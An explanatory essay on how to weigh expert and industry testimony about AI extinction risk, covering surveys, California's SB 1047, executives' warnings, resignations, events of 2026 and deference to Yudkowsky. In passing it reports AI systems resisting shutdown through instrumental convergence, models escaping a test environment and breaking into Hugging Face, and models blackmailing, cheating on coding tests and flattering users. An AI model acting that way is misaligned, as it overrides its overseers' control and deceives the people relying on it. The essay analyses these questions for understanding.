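The idea explains why a system built to cure a disease might resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its task. This could happen even though nobody gave the system a survival instinct and it has no ill will towards people. Without this step, the argument for AI risk can sound like a claim that machines will become conscious and hate us, which many researchers rightly find silly.

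Someone who doesn't know the idea has probably not assessed the argument. This weakens appeals to expert opinion equally for campaigners and for sceptics, who cite calm AI experts, many of whom may be rejecting the version they saw in films. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. If most of those participants don't know the argument either, their 5% or 10% is a general impression of their field. They know how AI systems work but haven't examined the reasons for thinking that those systems might become uncontrollable.

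Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause much of the scepticism. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. However, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Field also had each participant read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions significantly, but only 87 people remained at that stage, roughly 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect.

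### A legislature with experts on both sides

California's lawmakers faced this disagreement in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

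Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li, a Stanford professor, had created ImageNet, the labelled image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. A legislator who wanted to follow the most eminent scientists could have voted either way. Checking for conflicts of interest is one of the usual ways to choose between experts, but it would not have settled the choice here. Li had just founded an AI company and Ng invested in AI companies, but the bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce the risk.

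Much of the argument was about the bill's practical effects rather than extinction. Li wrote that it would hurt university researchers and small companies, because developers who feared liability for other people's misuse would stop releasing their models for anyone to adapt. Bengio replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models and mostly asked companies to do what they had already promised. Deep learning pioneers have no special authority on how liability affects investment, and lawmakers could not have learned from a survey of P(doom) whether $100 million was the right threshold.

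The legislature passed the bill by large majorities despite the split among scientists, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group to advise him. After the group reported in 2025, he signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

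## Warnings from company leaders and departing employees

Two of the scientists who opposed SB 1047 had stakes in AI companies. The heads of the largest AI companies have far more money at stake, and several of them warn that the technology they sell might kill everyone. Some of their employees have resigned and given the same warning. These people know more than almost anyone about the most advanced systems, including ones the public hasn't seen. But listeners who can't check the warnings have to consider whether these people would give them even if they weren't true.

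### How interest changes the weight of testimony

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener gives some danger from AI a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. A chief executive then warns about it. Warnings help him attract recruits and please regulators, so he would probably give one either way, with a probability of 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so her estimate rises only to about 13%. Silence would have changed her estimate more, lowering it to about 5%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or one half.

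Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a researcher is five times likelier to resign in protest when the danger is real than when it isn't, his resignation raises her odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. The resignation is stronger evidence than a chief executive's warning because the researcher would rarely give up a good job over a danger that didn't exist. The chief executive may be just as honest, but his interests make him likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real.

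The 36% is correct only if the listener had picked out that researcher beforehand. In practice she hears about whoever resigns, and a large AI company has thousands of employees. Anthropic has 5,300, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Suppose each of 5,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Even with no danger, the company would almost certainly see at least one such resignation that year.

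| What the listener learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive warns | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| A researcher picked out in advance resigns in protest | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 36% |
| At least one of 5,000 employees does so, at the same rates | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 10% |
| At least one of 5,000 does so, at a tenth of those rates | 92% | 39% | 2.3 | 21% |

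How much to discount a resignation therefore depends on how rare such resignations are, so it would help to count them. At the higher rates, the company should expect about 25 in a year if the danger is real and about five if it isn't, though even five would get plenty of press coverage. It also helps to know what the person worked on and what reasons they gave.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

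On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton objected the same day to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how this would affect the company.

Hinton's departure is weak evidence by itself. He was 75 and told another interviewer that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might well have retired whatever he thought about AI. But leaving freed him from an employer whose interests might have kept him quiet.

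Hinton's change of mind counts for more. He stopped believing that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He had spent most of his life developing neural networks and had good reason to resist concluding that they were dangerous. The selection problem is also smaller for him, because any list of the most important AI researchers in 2022 would have included him. It would also have included Yann LeCun, who wasn't alarmed.

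Hinton also gave a reason for concern that people could consider without trusting him. Many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, whereas people have to pass on their knowledge slowly, through language. The New York Times reported in its headline that the "Godfather of A.I." had left Google and was warning of danger, so people who read only the headline learned about his authority but not his argument.

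### September 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July Sam Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents involving its own models. Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development.

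On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

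The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases.

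Hubinger's reply is probably better evidence than Coxon's resignation. Very few people do his job, which reduces the selection problem, and a company preparing to sell shares is very unlikely to advertise that it has no plan. However, people who take jobs in alignment are often worried before they start, so what he learned at Anthropic may have had little effect on his estimate.

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

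- companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He also gave an unusually specific warning that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

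Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that AI development should slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

President Trump dismissed fears of extinction two days before Amodei's essay appeared, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On Sunday 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but wanted to preserve America's lead over China. The next day he called the concerns "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary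 commitments.

### Sequence and cause

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, correctly notes that the leaders' consensus "came after" Coxon's warning. But the sequence of events doesn't show that the resignation led to the essay, the essay to the agreement among rivals, or the agreement to the accord.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of view, and neither involved Coxon. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. Both developments came before the resignation, as did Anthropic's call in June and the employees' letter in July, which Amodei signed. But a chief executive has little reason to credit someone who has just accused him of gambling with people's lives. Coxon may have affected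 the essay's timing, and he surely enlarged its audience. A dated draft from August would be better evidence than either man's account.

Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei, so their agreement added little independent evidence. Altman had said something similar in July, and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014. Both also ran companies that would benefit if Anthropic slowed down. Altman took a more expensive step when OpenAI put off its stock-market listing and said it would continue its safety efforts, though companies postpone listings for many reasons.

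The cause of the accord is even less clear. Nothing Trump said in mid-September suggests that the warnings had persuaded him. Garekar reports that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act before the midterm elections, and that Trump was already planning to summon AI executives to a meeting. The July break-ins had given the government its own reason to act.

There is some evidence that Amodei's essay influenced the content of the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators, so the president could ask for them without forcing anything on either company.

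### The marketing charge

The crude version of this charge is that executives invent a danger to make their products look powerful. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department "called 'existential risk.'" Coxon anticipated the accusation and denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt."

A better version of the argument accepts that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. Amodei's account of his strategy supports this argument. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If a reputation for safety attracts staff and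 customers, companies whose leaders warn about AI will tend to prosper whether or not the warnings are correct. We should therefore expect to hear warnings from successful AI companies even if there is no danger.

Warnings can also be bad for business. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one had some basis, because the president had already publicly called the industry's concerns a hoax.

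Altman's record doesn't fit the marketing theory neatly either. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that he didn't mention this threat when he addressed Congress in 2023. He listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity instead. If talk of extinction was a sales technique, it is odd that he didn't use it there. Yet he signed the extinction statement two weeks later, so he wasn't simply hiding his views from the public.

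### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, said that Amodei's essay smacked of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests rather than the public's. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says the fears are "becoming a panic". Sacks would rely on product liability rather than government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told companies to slow down, without asking for anyone's permission, if they found their unreleased models frightening. He suspected that they wanted to slow down partly because they feared lawsuits.

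Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025. Amodei responded that month with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which describes "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of the company's purpose. This is an assurance of good faith, but it doesn't address the accusation, which is about who benefits.

Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as Anthropic's engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Bank supervisors avoid this problem because the government backs them. Karpf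 compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

Two further facts strengthen the charge. Amodei wanted government help with forms of coordination that might be illegal, and competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing not to compete. In October, a leak revealed a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the main bill in some ways and weaker in others. He considered it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

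Sacks's advice that companies slow down on their own ignores their main stated reason for not doing so, that a less careful competitor would take the lead. He is right that they don't need permission for everything. Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. It is less clear that new rules would shut out small rivals, because the California law of 2025, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

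Trump made almost the opposite argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition. Sacks's objection is more plausible, because established companies in many industries have welcomed rules that they could afford and newcomers could not.

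The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine who would write the rules, who would pay the inspectors and which companies would bear the costs, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Karpf fully accepts the charge and wants the government to regulate AI companies more strictly than Amodei proposes.

### What motives can't settle

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that nobody can find out whether AI is dangerous by arguing about executives' schemes. Whether a chief executive wants to attract investors or impress lawmakers has no bearing on how a very capable machine would behave. People can learn how it would behave only by studying the machines and the arguments about them.

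This is correct, but it doesn't help a listener who can't follow the arguments and needs to know whose word to trust. For her, exposing a motive can make a warning worthless as evidence. If a chief executive would certainly have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate of the danger should stay at 10%. To lower it, critics would need evidence that the danger is unlikely, and a profit motive isn't evidence of that.

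The same skepticism applies to people who offer reassurance. Huang sells chips to AI companies, and Trump has centered his technology policy on staying ahead of China. Both would probably call the risks overblown even if the warnings were accurate.

The warnings also predate the companies. Turing and Good gave theirs decades before there were chatbots to sell, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI, and Amodei against his plan to make AI models ever larger. This chronology disproves the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't show why executives repeat the warning now. Yudkowsky and Soares had no product to sell, but their institute's funding depended on donors who took the danger seriously.

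Some politicians have called for action without deciding who is sincere. Senator Bernie Sanders treated the warnings as an admission by "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause AI development. The British politician Darren Jones wrote that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" before the companies went public. He concluded that "governments must now step in" either way.

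### Crying wolf

Critics also say AI companies have raised false alarms before. Their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, journalists had made GPT-2 famous as the AI that was "too dangerous to release". Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, helped develop the model.

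OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong if read as a prediction that the model would do serious harm. But OpenAI had described a possible harm and called the delay an experiment, and a precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. That defence is too convenient, however, if companies can use it every time. A company that won't count uneventful years against its warnings can't claim credit when something does go wrong, so it is better to judge each warning by what it predicted.

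In September 2026 Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and Anthropic published a report on how people were misusing Claude, including for cyberattacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Warnings that AI would make cyberattacks more common were therefore correct.

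These attacks don't confirm the more dramatic predictions. The National Cyber Security Centre said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. People directed them, whereas Amodei had warned of a swarm acting on its own. His period of 6 to 12 months doesn't begin until March 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that AI agents can attack targets nobody chose for them, but it was one of the reasons for his warning, so it can't also confirm that warning.

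A good record of predicting cyberattacks would give company leaders some credibility about the next few years of AI. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that such a record would add much less credibility to their warnings about extinction.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Amodei's company, Anthropic, began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week in *AISN #86*.

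The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the statement's signatories as a "rare coalition". Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey, also signed. All three could sign because the statement accuses Anthropic of acting against its own warnings, which someone can believe whether or not they think the warnings are true. Their signatures are therefore not evidence about the danger itself.

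The accusations are easier to check than a prediction of extinction. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the centre's three main charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said after the February change that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought it had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

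Anthropic's race to build AI is weak evidence about whether its leaders believe their own warnings, because someone who sincerely feared AI might also race to build it first if they thought others would build it anyway. A better test is whether they do all they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), proposes this test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* and argues that Amodei fails it. By Soares's account, when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, a claim that Coxon denied almost immediately.

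Amodei gave a general defence of the company in his second essay on pacing, published that November. He argues that Anthropic can reduce the risk from the whole industry if it shows that careful development is possible and competitors copy its methods. He says this works best if Anthropic is among the leaders, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He admits to "many mistakes" but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. On the day of the IPO, he promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

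Besides that promise, investors and the public have the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that NPR reports can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. This should give the company some protection from shareholders who want faster returns. But the seven co-founders, each with a stake worth more than $20 billion, can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore act together against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model.

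Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause is likely to cost the company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another essay. But it doesn't by itself stop the company from using unreleased models to build their successors, which is the danger that worries both Amodei and his critics. To address that danger, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would also bind his competitors.

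## Deference among people who work on AI risk

Open letters, surveys and warnings from company staff show the public that many experts are worried. Their number is weaker evidence if they took their views from one another, because five experts who rely on a single source provide no more evidence than one. People who work on AI risk have debated for years how far this applies to them. Much of the debate concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone except perhaps Nick Bostrom to develop the argument for AI risk.

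### How one opinion becomes eleven

Deference can be reasonable for each person who defers and still mislead outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people study AI risk and each independently estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe. All ten admire a leader who puts the chance at 95%. Each modestly gives the leader's estimate as much weight as their own, and so reports 50%. An outsider then hears ten experts agree on 50%, even though nobody's own reasoning led to that number.

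| | Own reasoning | Stated estimate | Stated estimate if the leader moved to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Each of the ten | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Average of all eleven | 13% | 54% | 5% |

The leader did one-eleventh of the thinking, but his view accounts for more than half of the stated average. A newcomer who spreads her trust evenly over all eleven people, to avoid relying too much on anyone, still gives him more than half of her trust. If he changed his mind, the other ten would each lower their estimates by 45 points without learning anything new about AI.

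None of the ten has been dishonest, but each published only a figure that combines their own estimate with the leader's. An outsider could work back to the 5% if they knew the leader's figure and how much weight each person gave it. People who state a P(doom), however, rarely say how much of it is their own judgment.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to write publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that the best people could hope for was to "die with dignity". That June, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he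 called extremely high.

Garfinkel suspected that many people, especially newcomers, had adopted Yudkowsky's pessimism by deferring to him or to others who had deferred to him ("deference cascades"). His best evidence was the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay about dignity. It contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if somebody else had written it. He had also come across the idea that Yudkowsky was practically the only person able to think clearly about the problem.

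Others have described similar deference about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who talked to more than five funders about research on raising human intelligence recalled that all of them dismissed it because AI would come too soon. This person thinks many people who say this are repeating reasons they never worked through and can't discuss. These anecdotes come from people who were already worried about deference, and they can't show how common it is.

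Most of Garfinkel's essay is about Yudkowsky's forecasts, including two that did not come true. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

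In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI able to reprogram itself, written by a few programmers with little computing power and some deep insights. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which is closer to how companies have built AI since. In 2022, Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's prediction was very likely to fail. Part of it looks better now that AI systems are helping to build their successors, but they are doing so inside some of the richest companies in the world, with enormous amounts of computing power.

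The remaining examples are arguments that Yudkowsky had, in Garfinkel's view, oversold. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky already put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that assumed AI would improve very suddenly. Many researchers later moved away from that assumption. He also relied on a theorem showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single quantity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorem is little help in predicting how a future AI will behave, because almost any behaviour can count as maximising something. After reading the replies to his essay, Garfinkel thought he might drop the theorem from his list.

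### The replies

Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked", and his critics agreed. One complained that the clearest failures came from a period Yudkowsky had long disowned. Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name, and he had described the 2001 timescale as "only a guess". The critic still believed Yudkowsky's later arguments, so he didn't count them as mistakes. He was also confident that he could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in the community.

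Another reader answered that a bad prediction stays on a forecaster's record even if he disowns it. Garfinkel added that the nanotechnology forecast differed from a silly school essay, because few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everybody and then found an organisation to deal with it, and because the forecast closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

Critics are right that Garfinkel's list of failures is selective. It can't show how often the forecaster is right, and Garfinkel didn't attempt the full count of predictions that could. But accepting a probability near 100% on trust is reasonable only if the forecaster's record is exceptional, and a few clear failures are enough to make that doubtful.

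Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident and that people relied on him too heavily. But Ngo thought Garfinkel's essay was unfair, because "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anybody who breaks new ground, and cautious people have cleaner records partly because they make fewer bold claims. Ngo said he would defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, but much less about exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker isn't necessarily reliable at estimating probabilities. He argued that the community had already decided to take the ideas seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

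Shah used pandemic prevention to show why the number matters. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic can make a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the same work can make a difference in half of all cases, so it is worth 5,000 times as much. Another participant guessed that the 99.99% left out what Yudkowsky called "miracles" and that Yudkowsky's overall figure was about 95%, which would reduce the difference from 5,000 times to ten. A funder who defers to a number without checking what it leaves out could misspend a lot of money.

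Ngo also observed that the community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than the old predictions. It is good evidence if people moved because they had checked the arguments or seen AI develop as Yudkowsky expected. If they moved because they admired him, their agreement is not independent evidence that he is right. Ngo described how a group can lose track of the difference. People who blend their own views with other people's sound better calibrated than people who report only their own reasoning, so others prefer to trust them, and everyone ends up "deferring to people who are deferring to people".

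### Where people hear the argument

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in January 2023 why he distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%. One of his reasons was that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while nobody had spent as long looking for arguments against. People who find the case absurd don't usually make a career of refuting it. A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics, where Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so its defenders tend to have better-prepared answers whether or not God exists.

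People who worry about AI risk may have more rebuttals than doubters do simply because they have spent more time on the subject. This is a problem for Goldman's suggestion that a novice can learn something from which expert has a rebuttal for every point. Sempere noticed that each doubter tends to arrive with a different objection and to meet somebody who has answered it many times. Nobody collects all the objections and weighs them together.

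Sempere's other reason was social. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he had seen at a summer camp on rationality how impressionable people become when they are away from their normal lives. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking, had organised the camp until 2019. One of its co-founders wrote after leaving that the center had half-hidden a further aim, to make people afraid of AI and perhaps recruit them to work on it. Sempere's objection is that isolation makes people more likely to accept many kinds of belief, including false ones. An outsider therefore learns little from a conversion in such a setting, because it could easily have happened even if the belief were false.

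He called his account highly personal, and said that it drew on the years 2016 to 2019 and that the camp had since tried to change. People who move to the Bay Area may also learn more about AI there, or may move because they already worry about it. It is still reasonable to ask people who worry about AI who convinced them, and where.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the same community from outside. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,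 finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company, where she reads safety papers in her spare time. Such a student could easily think that the club, the forums and the papers had each confirmed the danger independently.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors had accepted money from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried without looking into the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people who didn't agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but really liked the community.

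Particle physicists also have a shared culture, and they rely on one another's word even more heavily, as Hardwig showed with his example of a paper that had 99 authors. So having a close community doesn't show that its beliefs are wrong. Whether outsiders can check those beliefs is what matters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, based on Ahmed's study, about heavy reliance on trust and reputation in a group that is small for the influence it has on policy.

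Money and friendship connect many of the people whom an outsider might count as independent voices on AI risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Many researchers in the Bay Area have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the companies whose systems they study. According to a critical paper that Transformer quotes, a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, had written most of the papers that claimed to find "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims.

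Many of these researchers publish on the forum LessWrong rather than in journals. David Krueger, who had earlier listed the rules of thumb that researchers use to dismiss AI risk, asked some of them why. They answered that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. A better excuse is that the field moves quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that three months in AI is like three years in the rest of the world. But a forum post is less likely than a journal paper to reach a reviewer who doesn't know the author or share her fears, and that reviewer's agreement would count for more than another friend's.

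The field has become more open since its early years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says it responded to criticism of its homogeneity by taking in work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, not just AI models. Transformer found that AI safety had become very popular in university computer science departments. People who enter the field these ways are more likely to have formed their own opinions, though they may still read the same forums.

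### A book that claimed certainty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded two months later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that they had wanted to answer the AI safety community's standard argument, but that the community had "a central figure", Yudkowsky, instead of a standard argument, so they answered his book. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong, but readers can check their objections for themselves.

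The book argues that current training methods will give an AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In the chapter that makes this case, Barnett and colleagues found a conversation of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems. The book's online supplement does list real incidents, including models that attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues think these failings are recognisably human and so count against the idea that AI has alien motives.

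Barnett and colleagues object mainly that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book fits whatever happens. If an AI behaves badly, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. The critics compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it merely because the cookies don't rule it out. They call the book's approach closer to theology than to science. They would rather make AI safe as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes, by testing each version and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think developers will get only one try with a system strong enough to defeat us.

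One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that some dangers won't appear until AI is very capable, so we can't wait for experiments before taking them seriously. When researchers produce the dangerous behaviour in a test, critics tend to dismiss the test as artificial. Another defender of the pessimists has argued that their view is no less falsifiable than their opponents'. If two people both expect AI to keep getting more capable, and disagree only about whether it kills us at the end, nothing that happens before the end can refute one without refuting the other.

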